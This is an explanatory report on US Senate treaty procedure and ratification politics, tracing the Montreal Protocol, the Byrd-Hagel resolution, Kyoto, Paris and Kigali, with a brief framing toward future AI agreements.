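# US Senate ratification politics from the Montreal Protocol to Kyoto and Paris, and what they imply for AI agreements

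## How the United States joins and leaves an international agreement

The United States makes international agreements in several legal forms, and the form determines whose approval the president needs. The Constitution describes only the treaty, which under Article II the president makes with the "advice and consent" of the Senate. Two-thirds of the senators present must agree. Since the Second World War, presidents have made most agreements in other forms, which require less Senate support or none.

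Environmental agreements show how much it can matter whether a president seeks Senate approval. In 1988 the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, by 83 votes to 0. In July 1997 it voted 95–0 to warn the president against the kind of climate treaty that became the Kyoto Protocol that December, and no president ever submitted the protocol for its approval. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change without a Senate vote, and Donald Trump has since withdrawn the United States from it twice. When nearly 200 nations met in Turkey for the UN climate talks in November 2026, the US government stayed away, but visiting American politicians promised that the country would rejoin the Paris Agreement (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, Reuters). A US commitment on artificial intelligence would have to take one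 of the same legal forms.

### From signature to ratification

The executive branch negotiates and signs treaties, but for most modern treaties the signature does not yet bind the country. Presidents stopped consulting the Senate during talks soon after August 1789, when George Washington went there in person for advice on treaties with the Southern Indians. According to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), observers reported that the visit frustrated Washington so much that he vowed never to repeat it.

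The president then sends the text to the Senate with supporting papers. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a guide by Congress's own research staff, describes the steps that follow. The treaty goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it to the full Senate favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or take no action. A bill dies when a two-year Congress ends, but a treaty stays before the Senate until the Senate disposes of it or agrees to send it back to the president, so a neglected treaty can sit in committee for decades. If the committee has reported a treaty but the full Senate has not finished with it when the Congress ends, the treaty returns to the committee, which must report it again before the full Senate can act on it.

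Once reported, the treaty goes on the Executive Calendar, the list of treaties and nominations ready for the floor. The Senate must then wait at least a day before considering it, unless it waives the delay. When the majority leader brings the treaty up, senators first consider the text. They can amend it by simple majority, but the other parties then have to accept the change. Britain accepted such a change in 1795, when the Senate insisted on suspending an article of the Jay Treaty that restricted American trade in the West Indies. The Senate often skips this stage by unanimous consent.

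The final vote is on a resolution of ratification, a short text stating that the Senate advises and consents to the treaty's ratification. Senators can attach conditions to it, again by simple majority. Mulligan distinguishes three common types. A reservation changes US obligations under the treaty, an understanding explains how the United States interprets a provision, and a declaration states the Senate's position on a related matter. A president who wants to ratify the treaty has to accept all the conditions.

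The name of the resolution misleads many people, because the president, not the Senate, ratifies treaties. Arthur Rynearson, a former Senate lawyer, explains in an interview on the U.S. Senate's website that the president needs the Senate's consent to ratify a treaty but may still decline to go ahead after getting it. For a treaty among many countries, the president completes ratification by depositing a signed instrument with the depositary, the office that keeps the list of parties. For the climate and ozone treaties, that office is the UN Secretary-General. The deposit commits the country under international law once the treaty is in force. Some treaty provisions also need an ordinary statute before American courts can enforce them, and the House of Representatives must pass that statute as well as the Senate.

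### Two-thirds of those present

The rule in the *United States Senate Manual, 112th Congress* requires two-thirds of "the Senators present" on the final question, so absent senators don't count. The resolution needs the votes of two-thirds of those voting, rounded up. When 83 senators voted on the Montreal Protocol, approval required 56 votes, and 28 opponents could have blocked it. In 2022, 96 senators voted on the Kigali Amendment, which extends the Montreal Protocol to a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. Approval required 64 votes, and 33 opponents could have blocked it. If all 100 senators vote, approval requires 67 votes, and 34 opponents can block it.

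A treaty's supporters need two votes for every vote against it, so a doubtful senator who is absent hurts its chances less than one who votes no.

Senators can also debate a treaty at length before the vote to approve it. If some of them object to ending the debate, closing it (a step called cloture) takes 60 votes when every seat is filled, no matter how many senators attend. When 88 or fewer vote, cloture therefore takes more votes than approving the treaty.

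### The other legal forms

Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements* explains that every binding form of agreement can create the same obligations under international law. The forms differ in domestic law, so other governments need not care which one a president has used.

An Article II treaty is an agreement that has gone through the Senate procedure above. Treaties were the usual form in the country's early decades. Since the World War II era, they have made up less than 7 percent of US international agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). Nearly all the rest are executive agreements, which are binding but which the president does not submit to the Senate for advice and consent. Lawyers classify these by the source of the president's authority.

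A congressional-executive agreement rests on a statute, which both houses pass by ordinary majorities. Usually Congress acts first, passing a law that lets the executive branch make agreements of a certain kind, as the CLOUD Act of 2018 did for data-sharing with foreign governments. More rarely, it approves a finished text, as it did with the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020. Congress has authorised most executive agreements in advance.

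An executive agreement made under an earlier treaty needs no new vote, because the Senate gave the authority when it approved that treaty. The United States acquired its naval base at Guantánamo Bay through such an agreement, under a 1903 treaty. Existing treaties seem to be the least common basis for executive agreements today. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) reviewed the State Department's published reports since late 2023 and found that the department cited statutes most often and existing treaties least.

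The president can make a sole executive agreement without congressional approval, but its subject must fall within the president's own constitutional powers, such as recognising foreign governments or settling claims against them. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War was a sole executive agreement. The State Department has also relied on the president's constitutional powers alone for several other agreements, including a security agreement with Ukraine. Courts have said little about where those powers end.

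Courts have not said which subjects require an Article II treaty. In practice, the State Department chooses the form of each agreement using an internal procedure called Circular 175. The department weighs eight factors, only one of which is Congress's preference.

The United States also makes nonbinding commitments, which create no duty in international law. A government that breaks one may face political consequences, but it does not violate international law. The executive branch holds that it can make such commitments on practically any subject without asking Congress. A document's wording is a poor guide to whether it is binding. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) examined formal nonbinding agreements collected from 34 agencies and found that 45 percent used the word "shall" and 65 percent had a clause on termination or withdrawal.

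Their figures also show how far the binding forms have declined:

| President | Treaties sent to the Senate | Executive agreements signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | about 23 a year | 257 a year |
| George W. Bush | about 12 a year | 230 a year |
| Barack Obama | about 5 a year | 148 a year |
| Donald Trump, first term | 5 in three and a half years | – |
| Joe Biden, to the end of 2022 | 3 in two years | – |

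The State Department's published series, cited in the same article, lists 102 executive agreements for 2016 and 62 for 2022. Meanwhile, nonbinding agreements multiplied. Bradley and colleagues built two databases of more than 3,000 nonbinding agreements, partly by filing freedom-of-information requests with over twenty agencies. They compared the yearly totals from 1989 to 2016 with a complete set of the binding agreements that the State Department had reported to Congress. By the end of that period, nonbinding agreements were starting to outnumber binding ones.

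The collection is missing many documents. The Defense Department alone identified 6,000 relevant ones but had handed over only several hundred, so the true number of nonbinding agreements is probably higher. Growth over time is less certain, since agencies may simply have kept or posted more of their recent papers, but nearly all the officials the team interviewed said their agencies were relying on such agreements more. A count also gives a memorandum between two drug regulators the same weight as a nuclear deal. This is less of a problem because most of the consequential agreements of the three administrations before 2023 were nonbinding too. When a House committee asked in 2015 why the nuclear agreement with Iran was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry said, "you can't pass a treaty anymore."

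### What the president must report

When presidents make international agreements without the Senate's consent, Congress may not know what they have agreed to. Around 1970, Congress discovered that the executive branch had made military agreements without telling it, and in 1972 it passed the Case-Zablocki Act. The act originally required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every binding international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days of its entry into force. It did not cover nonbinding commitments until Congress amended it in 2022.

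Since September 2023, the Secretary of State has had to report every month to the leaders of both houses and to the two foreign affairs committees. Each report must list the agreements that the government concluded or that took effect in the previous month, with the text and legal authority for each. The reports must now also cover nonbinding instruments that are likely to have a significant impact on US foreign policy or that the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks about in writing. The department must also publish most of the texts within 120 days after they take effect. Nonbinding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies are exempt.

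Compliance with the reporting law has been patchy. *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 311 agreements and instruments reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Of these, 90 reached Congress late, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. The State Department gave no individual legal basis for nonbinding instruments and instead used one standard paragraph about the president's constitutional powers. *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis 2026) points out that 88 of the 311 were nonbinding. That share, 28 percent, is well below what the databases of Bradley and colleagues would suggest, presumably because the law leaves out minor instruments and all of the military's.

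The Act gives Congress information but no veto. Legislators who object to an agreement have to pass a law, cut off funding or apply political pressure. They can also set a stricter rule for a particular case, as they did when they required the president to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran, binding or nonbinding, for review.

### Leaving, and where five agreements stand

The Constitution sets out no procedure for leaving a treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*. The law professor Curtis Bradley told E&E News for *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* that presidents have made almost all US withdrawals of the last 50 years on their own. Lawyers still dispute how far that power goes.

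The international rules for leaving are simpler. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the parent treaty of Kyoto and Paris, and the Paris Agreement have nearly identical exit clauses. A country that has been a party for three years can give the depositary written notice, and its withdrawal takes effect one year after the notice arrives. According to the depositary's formal notification, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the United States gave its second notice of withdrawal from Paris on 27 January 2025, effective 27 January 2026. The notification for the UNFCCC, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), lists the notice as given on 27 February 2026 and effective on 27 February 2027, so the United States remains a party to the convention for now. The Senate approved the UNFCCC unanimously, according to Reuters' *Trump withdrawal from bedrock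 UN climate treaty raises legal questions* (2026).

| Agreement | Purpose | US legal form | Senate vote | US status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Article II treaty | 83–0 in 1988 | Party |
| UNFCCC (1992) | Keep greenhouse gases in the atmosphere below a dangerous level | Article II treaty | Unanimous approval in 1992 | Party until 27 February 2027 |
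| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Set binding emission limits for industrialised countries | Signed in 1998, never sent to the Senate | None on the treaty; 95–0 warning in 1997 | Never a party |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Limit warming through targets that each country sets for itself | Executive agreement, on a disputed legal basis | None | Not a party since 27 January 2026 |
| Kigali Amendment (2016) | Phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate | Article II treaty | 69–27 in 2022 | Party |

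## Learning what the Senate will accept before the talks end: the resolutions of 1987 and 1997

A president who negotiates a treaty without knowing what two-thirds of the Senate will accept may end up with a text that cannot pass. Senators can warn the president by passing a sense-of-the-Senate resolution, a statement of opinion that needs only a simple majority and has no legal force. They passed one in June 1987, during the ozone talks, urging Ronald Reagan's negotiators to get deeper cuts than some of his advisers wanted. They passed another in July 1997, during the climate talks, telling Bill Clinton's negotiators which terms to refuse.

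### June 1987: a push for deeper ozone cuts

By the spring of 1987, governments had held three rounds of talks on controlling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere and were used in refrigerators, foams and solvents. The chairman's draft would have frozen production and consumption within two years of the treaty taking effect, cut them by 20 percent two years later, and cut them by a further 30 percent two to four years after that.

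Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that the draft split the Reagan administration. The lead US negotiator, Richard Benedick, described the dispute to the deputy secretary of state in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987). The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted cuts that would happen on schedule unless the parties voted to stop them. The Interior Department and the White House science office opposed any cut beyond the first 20 percent, and wanted even that one to wait for a majority vote after a scientific review in 1990.

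The Senate passed S. Res. 226 by 80–2 on Friday 5 June. The Congressional Record index lists fourteen pages of debate under *Ozone*, including a letter from Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and another on skin cancer. In Benedick's summary, the senators called for a prompt, automatic reduction of at least 50 percent and for the virtual elimination of the chemicals. The 50 percent figure equaled the chairman's two cuts combined, and by calling for an automatic reduction, the senators sided with the State Department in the main argument within the administration.

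Benedick used the vote at once in his briefing for the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet group that was reviewing the US position and was due to meet on 11 June. He listed the resolution alongside two other pressures. Bills pending in both houses would have cut American CFCs by up to 95 percent whatever other countries did, and a court case could force the EPA to regulate alone. If the talks produced a weak treaty, American companies might therefore face strict rules that did not apply to their foreign competitors. The talking points called this the worst possible outcome for US industry and consumers.

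The resolution strengthened a position that already had powerful defenders, so it is hard to say how much the vote itself changed. Secretary of State George Shultz had made nearly the same argument in a letter to Attorney General Edwin Meese on 1 June, four days before the Senate acted. The main industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, had dropped its total opposition to controls in September 1986 and accepted that governments might limit the growth of production capacity. Some users of the chemicals, however, were still pressing for a retreat, judging by the press articles that senators put in the Record on 19 May. On 25 June a White House (1987) memorandum to the vice president and the cabinet called the negotiation one of "great importance". The protocol that governments adopted in Montreal that September required industrialised countries to halve their CFC consumption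 in stages.

The participation of developing countries was also an issue in 1987. A memorandum to Reagan from the Domestic Policy Council noted concern that not all emerging industrialised nations had taken part in the talks. The Interior Department and the science office wanted most or all potential producers, including developing countries, to join. Benedick replied that this was desirable but that the United States should not make it an absolute condition. He thought Interior and the science office were raising such points partly to prevent an agreement.

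He could wait for the developing countries to join because the United States, Japan and the European Community accounted for about 90 percent of world production and consumption, and the US delegation was seeking trade measures that would give other countries a reason to join. The climate negotiators had neither advantage in 1997, when the Senate made the participation of developing countries its central demand.

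### Byrd–Hagel, clause by clause

Under the UNFCCC of 1992, industrialised countries had set a voluntary aim of returning their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Most were going to miss it. In Berlin in April 1995, the parties agreed to negotiate stronger limits for industrialised countries by their December 1997 meeting in Kyoto. They also agreed that developing countries would take on no new commitments in that round. The Clinton administration supported this agreement, known as the Berlin Mandate. In July 1996 Tim Wirth, the State Department official in charge of climate policy, called for the new limits to be legally binding.

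Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, organised the response. They introduced S. Res. 98 on 12 June 1997, according to ProPublica's *S.RES.98*. By the day of the vote it had 65 sponsors, 45 Republicans and 20 Democrats.

The preamble of the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) calls the exemption for developing countries "environmentally flawed" and inconsistent with the need for global action. The operative text has two numbered paragraphs.

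Paragraph 1 advises that the United States should not sign any agreement under the UNFCCC, at Kyoto "or thereafter", that fails either of two conditions:

- **Developing countries.** If the agreement mandates new commitments to limit or reduce emissions for industrialised countries, it must also mandate "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period".
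- **Economic harm.** The agreement must not "result in serious harm to the economy of the United States".

Under paragraph 2, a president who submits an agreement for the Senate's advice and consent should include a detailed explanation of the laws and regulations needed to carry it out and an analysis of its costs to the economy. The preamble also recommends that the Senate's leaders appoint a bipartisan group to follow the talks.

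The condition on developing countries applies only when an agreement mandates new limits for industrialised countries, a point often missed in later arguments. An agreement that mandates none therefore cannot violate it. The condition on economic harm applies whether or not an agreement mandates such limits, but it does not specify a numerical threshold, a method of measurement or who decides whether the harm is serious.

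The Senate voted on Friday 25 July, a few days before negotiators were due to meet in Bonn. Debate lasted about two hours, and Pat Roberts of Kansas complained that he had two minutes for an issue that would affect "every pocketbook in America" while colleagues waited to catch their planes. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) lists 95 votes in favour, none against and five absences. Three of the absent senators were sponsors.

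### What senators meant by "commitments"

The speeches in *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (Congressional Record, 1997) show that the 95 senators who voted for the resolution had not agreed on what developing countries should have to do. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, said developing nations would have to comply with the same regulations as the United States, at the same time and in the same treaty. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky also spoke of the "same emission levels and timetables".

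Byrd wanted binding commitments from every major emitter, starting at once, with each country's limits matched to its level of industrial development. He thought the first steps could be modest, and said explicitly that he did not want to choke off the development of Mexico or China. But he would not accept the State Department's plan to settle the industrialised countries' limits in Kyoto and take up the developing countries' limits afterwards.

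Jeff Bingaman, a New Mexico Democrat, had not sponsored the resolution because he feared it would keep the United States from acting unless the world's poorest countries took the same steps at the same time. He asked Byrd on the record whether it required identical commitments. Byrd said no, and Bingaman voted for it. John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, asked almost the same question and got a similar answer, except on timing. Byrd told Bingaman that developing countries' commitments should begin "at the same time" as those of the developed world, but he told Chafee that they should begin "during the same compliance period". If that period lasts ten years, the second wording could let developing countries start years later than the first.

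Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, read the second phrase as loosely as he could. He said industrialised countries could start first, so long as developing countries committed to measurable reductions before the period ended. On that basis he considered the resolution compatible with the Berlin Mandate. John Kerry of Massachusetts, who managed the time for senators with reservations, thought a developing country might need two, three, five or more extra years to reach a goal. He too said he saw nothing in the resolution inconsistent with the mandate. Byrd replied that this was "not my view at all" and that he had written the resolution to be inconsistent with the mandate. Kerry then partly withdrew his remark.

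Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, noted in a statement for the Congressional Record that some people thought the text required identical emission levels and dates, while others thought it required only a common timetable. He voted yes, although he considered the second reading worthless because a country could meet a timetable with a target so lax that its emissions kept rising.

Senators also disagreed about emissions trading, which lets a country or company that finds cuts expensive pay for cuts somewhere else. Kerry and Lieberman considered it essential for keeping costs down. Byrd called it worth exploring and said it might encourage developing countries to accept binding limits. Hagel said he opposed it in any form. Including trading would have made a treaty more likely to meet the resolution's economic condition, but it would also have lost the support of Hagel, one of the resolution's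 two authors.

The administration agreed too. Max Baucus of Montana reported that Wirth had called Byrd's resolution "largely on the button", even though the resolution rejected the plan Wirth's department was following.

### Who lobbied

In 1987 the main industry group had come to accept some international limit, but in 1997 business, farmers and organised labour opposed the treaty together. Hagel said that the American Farm Bureau, the National Association of Manufacturers and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had all testified against the draft at his hearings. Eighteen farm and food organisations had written to Clinton in November 1996 to object to binding limits, warning that they might raise their concerns with Congress during ratification if he did not address them. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, had warned the Foreign Relations Committee about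 a European plan to pool national limits. Under that plan, Greece could raise its emissions by 30 percent while Belgium cut its own by 10 percent, and American companies would have no comparable freedom.

Organised labour's position probably explains much of the Democratic support. Jobs were the only reason Barbara Mikulski of Maryland gave for sponsoring the resolution. The AFL-CIO expected the treaty to eliminate between 1.25 and 1.5 million jobs. A newspaper article that Hagel put in the Record gave a figure of 250,000, and Wendell Ford of Kentucky spoke of as many as 600,000 a year. A study for the Energy Department found that every primary aluminium plant in the country could close by 2010.

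These forecasts depended on the treaty's terms, which nobody yet knew, including whether it would allow emissions trading. Baucus recalled that trading in sulphur dioxide permits had cut acid rain for less than a tenth of the cost that industry had predicted. The senators were asking for a cost analysis that the White House had recently given up on producing. According to Hagel, Janet Yellen, then Clinton's chief economic adviser, had just told a House committee that the administration's long-promised economic study had failed.

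The consequences of failed talks had also changed since 1987. When Benedick argued for an ozone treaty, American companies expected strict domestic rules if the talks failed. In 1997 no comparable climate bill was close to passing Congress, so an aluminium company or a coal miner would face no new costs if the talks failed.

### What happened to Kyoto

The Senate's leaders set up the monitoring group that the resolution had recommended, with Hagel as its chairman. Byrd (1998) told his colleagues in *Global Climate Change* that Hagel, Kerry, Chafee, Lieberman, Baucus and Mike Enzi of Wyoming had all put considerable time into the Kyoto talks as part of the US delegation. The Clinton administration must have had enough information about the Senate, since two of these six had spoken on the floor for the strictest kind of treaty or against rushing to sign one.

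The talks ended on 11 December 1997. Industrialised countries accepted binding limits on their average emissions from 2008 to 2012, and the US limit was 7 percent below the 1990 level. The text allowed emissions trading, which American negotiators had fought for, but placed no new limits on developing countries. In January 1998 Byrd said the Senate's observers had reported "mixed results".

The administration signed the protocol on 12 November 1998, although the Senate had advised against signing any agreement of this kind. Clinton said he would not submit the protocol to the Senate until key developing countries agreed to participate meaningfully. They did not, and he left office in January 2001 without submitting it.

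George W. Bush rejected the protocol within two months of taking office. On 13 March 2001, he wrote to Hagel and three other sponsors of the resolution, Jesse Helms, Larry Craig and Pat Roberts, that he opposed it because it exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India, and would cause serious harm to the US economy. These objections matched the Senate's two conditions almost word for word. Bush also cited the 95–0 vote as proof of a clear consensus against Kyoto. But the Senate had voted more than four months before the protocol existed, and some of the 95, such as Lieberman and Patty Murray of Washington, had said in the debate that they wanted a climate treaty.

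### Why the negotiators accepted it

American negotiators agreed to a text that did not meet a condition that every voting senator had endorsed. The Foreign Service Journal (2017), the magazine of the American diplomats' association, explains sympathetically that Vice President Al Gore tried in Kyoto to get developing countries to accept emissions limits, but they refused. Left with the choice of wrecking the agreement or accepting it, the delegation accepted it and hoped to overcome the opposition at home later.

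Jon Hovi, Detlef Sprinz and Guri Bang reached a less flattering conclusion in *Why the United States Did Not Become a Party to the Kyoto Protocol* (2012). They started from a puzzle in the theory of two-level games, which treats a negotiator as bargaining with foreign governments and with domestic politicians at once. On that theory, negotiators should shape a treaty so that it can win approval at home. To find out why this did not happen, the three political scientists interviewed 26 German, Norwegian and American participants in the climate talks and observers of them. They asked about three possible explanations:

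- The delegations in Kyoto thought the Senate was bluffing.
- The Europeans preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weaker one with it.
- The Clinton administration had given up on Senate approval and wanted an agreement that would make it look good on climate.

Each explanation had some support among the interviewees, but the last had considerably more. The evidence comes from only 26 people, who were recalling events years later and had reasons to blame someone else. Still, their accounts fit what the administration did next. If the White House had expected to win over the Senate, it would have needed a plan to change about 30 senators' minds. Clinton's stated plan was to wait for China and India to change their positions.

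The two accounts imply that by December 1997 the delegation had no text that would satisfy both the Senate and the developing countries. The Berlin Mandate had promised developing countries an exemption for this round, and they had negotiated on that basis for more than two years. Kyl complained that the administration had never presented the mandate to the Senate for approval. If the administration had consulted senators properly in 1995, it might have learned of their objection before it made the promise. By July 1997, it had less than five months to withdraw the promise.

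### Three agreements against the two conditions

The two conditions can also be used to test later agreements, but the results depend heavily on whose interpretation of "commitments" one uses. Kyoto failed under Lott's, Byrd's and Lieberman's interpretations because it mandated new limits for industrialised countries and none for developing ones. Failing one condition was enough, so it did not matter whether Kyoto would also have caused serious economic harm. That depended on how much emissions trading other countries allowed in practice, and forecasts differed widely.

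Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country must submit a target for its own emissions, but no country is legally obliged to achieve it. On the wording of the resolution, Paris mandates no new limits for industrialised countries, so the condition on developing countries does not apply. A critic could answer that Paris avoids the condition only because it does so little of what Byrd wanted, which was specific and binding limits on China. As for economic harm, the United States picks its own target and so largely decides its own economic costs. An opponent of the target can still call the harm serious, and the resolution does not settle that disagreement.

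The 1997 resolution covers only agreements under the UNFCCC, so its test does not formally apply to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which amends the Montreal Protocol. Kigali is still a useful comparison because HFCs are greenhouse gases and its limits on them bind all parties. Industrialised countries began their cuts in 2019 and finish them in 2036. Most developing countries, including China, had to freeze their consumption in 2024, and a smaller group that includes India has until 2028. Both groups of developing countries therefore start before the industrialised countries finish. That schedule satisfies Lieberman's reading of the resolution and what Byrd told Chafee, but not what Byrd told Bingaman, and it falls far short of Lott's demand for the same regulations at the same time.

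Senator Tom Carper of Delaware said that ratifying Kigali would bring billions of dollars in economic benefits and some 150,000 American jobs by 2027, The Columbian reported. This was an advocate's forecast, but no senator had made a similar one for Kyoto in 1997.

| Agreement | Limits on industrialised countries | Limits on developing countries | Condition on developing countries | Condition on economic harm |
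|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Binding, 2008–2012 | None | Fails on every reading | Disputed |
| Paris Agreement | Each country sets its own target | Each country sets its own target | Does not apply, since Paris mandates no limits | Depends on the target the US chooses |
| Kigali Amendment (outside the resolution's scope) | Binding, 2019–2036 | Binding, starting in 2024 or 2028 | Passes on Lieberman's reading, fails on Lott's | Passes, if Carper's forecast is roughly right |

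The Senate accepted later deadlines for developing countries long before it approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022. According to a report of the 107th U.S. Congress, it consented in November 1991 to the London Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which gave those countries a separate timetable and set up a fund to help them. So when senators have voted on actual environmental treaties, they have wanted developing countries to have a binding schedule of some kind, which Kyoto lacked, but they have not insisted on identical obligations.

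### A veto, a demand or a free vote

People have used the resolution to support different claims about the Senate. Ben Lieberman, a policy analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, treated it as a standing rule. In *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, he argued that the words "or thereafter" made it apply to all future climate negotiations, and that the Obama administration should agree to nothing that violated it. Bush's letter used the vote in much the same way. Some senators had read the resolution this way from the start. Roberts, for example, described it as putting the Senate on record against any legally binding greenhouse treaty sponsored by the United Nations.

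The text does not support Roberts, because it describes a binding treaty that the Senate could accept. Lieberman of Heritage is right about the words "or thereafter", but one Senate's opinion does not bind later ones. A president who uses the resolution to judge what the current Senate will accept is relying on the views that a different group of senators held in 1997.

Byrd said he was making a demand. "I am not out to kill the treaty," he told Kerry, though he promised to help kill it in public view if developing countries were let off. Murkowski of Alaska thought the resolution would strengthen the negotiators' hand, and Enzi called it a "treaty enhancer". Negotiators often use a difficult legislature this way, telling the other side that they would like to concede but could never get the concession approved at home. For this to work, the other side had to believe the United States would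 stay out, and care enough to give something up. Gore's failure suggests that developing countries did not. The negotiators tried to get what the Senate wanted, failed, and then accepted the text anyway, so the common complaint that they ignored the Senate is a little unfair.

Even a successful negotiation might not have won the Senate's consent. James Inhofe of Oklahoma, a sponsor, announced that he would vote against the treaty whatever happened to the resolution. Kerry described the sponsors as a "strange hybrid" that included people who wanted no treaty at all. Nobody counted the senators who felt that way, but 34 would have been enough to block the treaty.

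That mixture lends some weight to the suspicion that the Senate was bluffing, which Hovi and his colleagues raised with their interviewees. Senators risked almost nothing by voting yes. The resolution created no obligation, the administration had praised it, and it was vague enough for Lott and Lieberman to support while wanting opposite things. Wellstone of Minnesota and Boxer of California, two of the Senate's most liberal members, voted with Helms. The 95–0 vote is therefore weak evidence of how many senators would have rejected a treaty with, for example, a late and modest limit for China.

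The 1997 resolution was much better evidence about how the Senate would treat an agreement that set no limit for China. Sixty-five senators had sponsored it before the vote. Even if all the others had supported Kyoto, and Kyl plainly would not have, the administration would have needed 32 of the 65 sponsors to abandon a condition they had signed in order to reach 67 votes.

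## Winning two-thirds: the Montreal Protocol and its amendments

Ronald Reagan sent the Montreal Protocol to the Senate on 21 December 1987. Senators approved it by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March 1988, after two minutes of debate, and Reagan signed the instrument of ratification on 5 April. The other seventeen senators were absent, according to the congressional vote database Voteview (*100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*).

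Such a quick vote was possible because the people who might have fought the treaty had already finished arguing about it.

### What was settled before the vote

By November 1987 the Interior Department and the White House science office had dropped their opposition to deeper cuts. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, and John Negroponte, who ran its environmental bureau, asked Secretary of State George Shultz to send the treaty to Reagan. They reported in *Transmittal to the Senate of the Montreal Protocol* (1987) that every key agency and the staff of the Domestic Policy Council had agreed to the signature. The clearance list on their report to Reagan includes officials from both Interior and the science office. Senators who opposed the treaty would probably have found few allies in the cabinet.

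The State Department had also consulted Congress, industry and environmental groups during the talks. Many companies that used the chemicals wanted looser limits, while some environmental groups and senators wanted stricter ones. But both sides broadly agreed that international controls were better than American controls alone, and that the United States should ratify the text as it stood. Sofaer and Negroponte were recommending the treaty, so they had a reason to play down any remaining opposition, but the unanimous vote four months later suggests there was little of it.

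The treaty also needed no new statute, so the House of Representatives had no bill to hold up. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and section 157 of the Clean Air Act already let the EPA regulate any substance or activity that it reasonably expected to damage the ozone layer and endanger public health or welfare. The EPA planned to propose its rules on 1 December 1987, three weeks before Reagan sent the treaty to the Senate. The treaty required little money, since it contained no mandatory payments and the State Department expected to cover the American share of the secretariat's costs from existing budgets.

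American companies could also see that their foreign competitors would face limits. The protocol froze each industrialised country's consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20 percent by 1994 and by 50 percent by 1999. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. From the fourth year they also had to stop importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to sell cheap CFCs would therefore lose its customers in member countries.

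Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got a ten-year delay, and no senator voted against the treaty because of it. The delay had an end date, unlike the exemption that the Senate attacked in 1997.

The treaty could take effect only when at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. The United States and the European Community each consumed about 30 percent. Without the United States, almost every other large consumer would have had to join. Reagan (1987) told senators that American ratification was necessary for the treaty to take effect and would encourage other countries to follow. Melvyn Levitsky, the State Department's executive secretary, repeated the first point in *Ratification of the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Levitsky 1988), the memorandum forwarding the instrument for signature.

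The 1988 vote is therefore better evidence of how much a president can settle before submitting a treaty than of how to persuade a hostile Senate, because the Senate wasn't hostile.

### Adjustments: tighter limits without a new vote

Halving CFCs soon looked inadequate. In his signing statement, Reagan noted that data from the previous few weeks had shown how fast knowledge of ozone depletion was growing. He praised the treaty's mechanism for changing its limits, saying its wisdom was "already being realized" (Reagan Library, 1988).

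Through a procedure called adjustment, the parties can change the schedule for any chemical the protocol already covers. They must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new schedule binds every party six months after the depositary notifies them, without further ratification. In theory, other countries could therefore impose a tighter limit on the United States over its objection.

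The parties to the Montreal Protocol have never held a vote. When a dispute over committee seats came to a head in July 2026, officials hoped to avoid one because it would have been the first in the protocol's history, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). So the parties have made every adjustment by consensus, and any US administration could have objected.

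The Senate knew about this mechanism when it voted. The State Department's report, which Reagan enclosed with the treaty, explained that regular scientific reviews could lead to changes in the schedule and the reduction target. By consenting to the treaty, senators agreed to later cuts of unknown size.

At their meeting in London in June 1990, the parties replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out of the original CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) by 2000. The United States had been required to halve its CFCs and now had to eliminate them, but the Senate never voted on the change.

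The London meeting also added new chemicals and created the fund for developing countries. These changes did need a Senate vote, because the parties made them by amendment. Bush (1991), in *Message to the Senate Transmitting an Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, asked senators to consent to the amendment and enclosed the adjustments only for their information.

Congress also gave adjustments force in domestic law. When it amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, it defined the Montreal Protocol to include any adjustments the parties adopt. The EPA must therefore follow each tightened schedule, even if Congress passes no new law.

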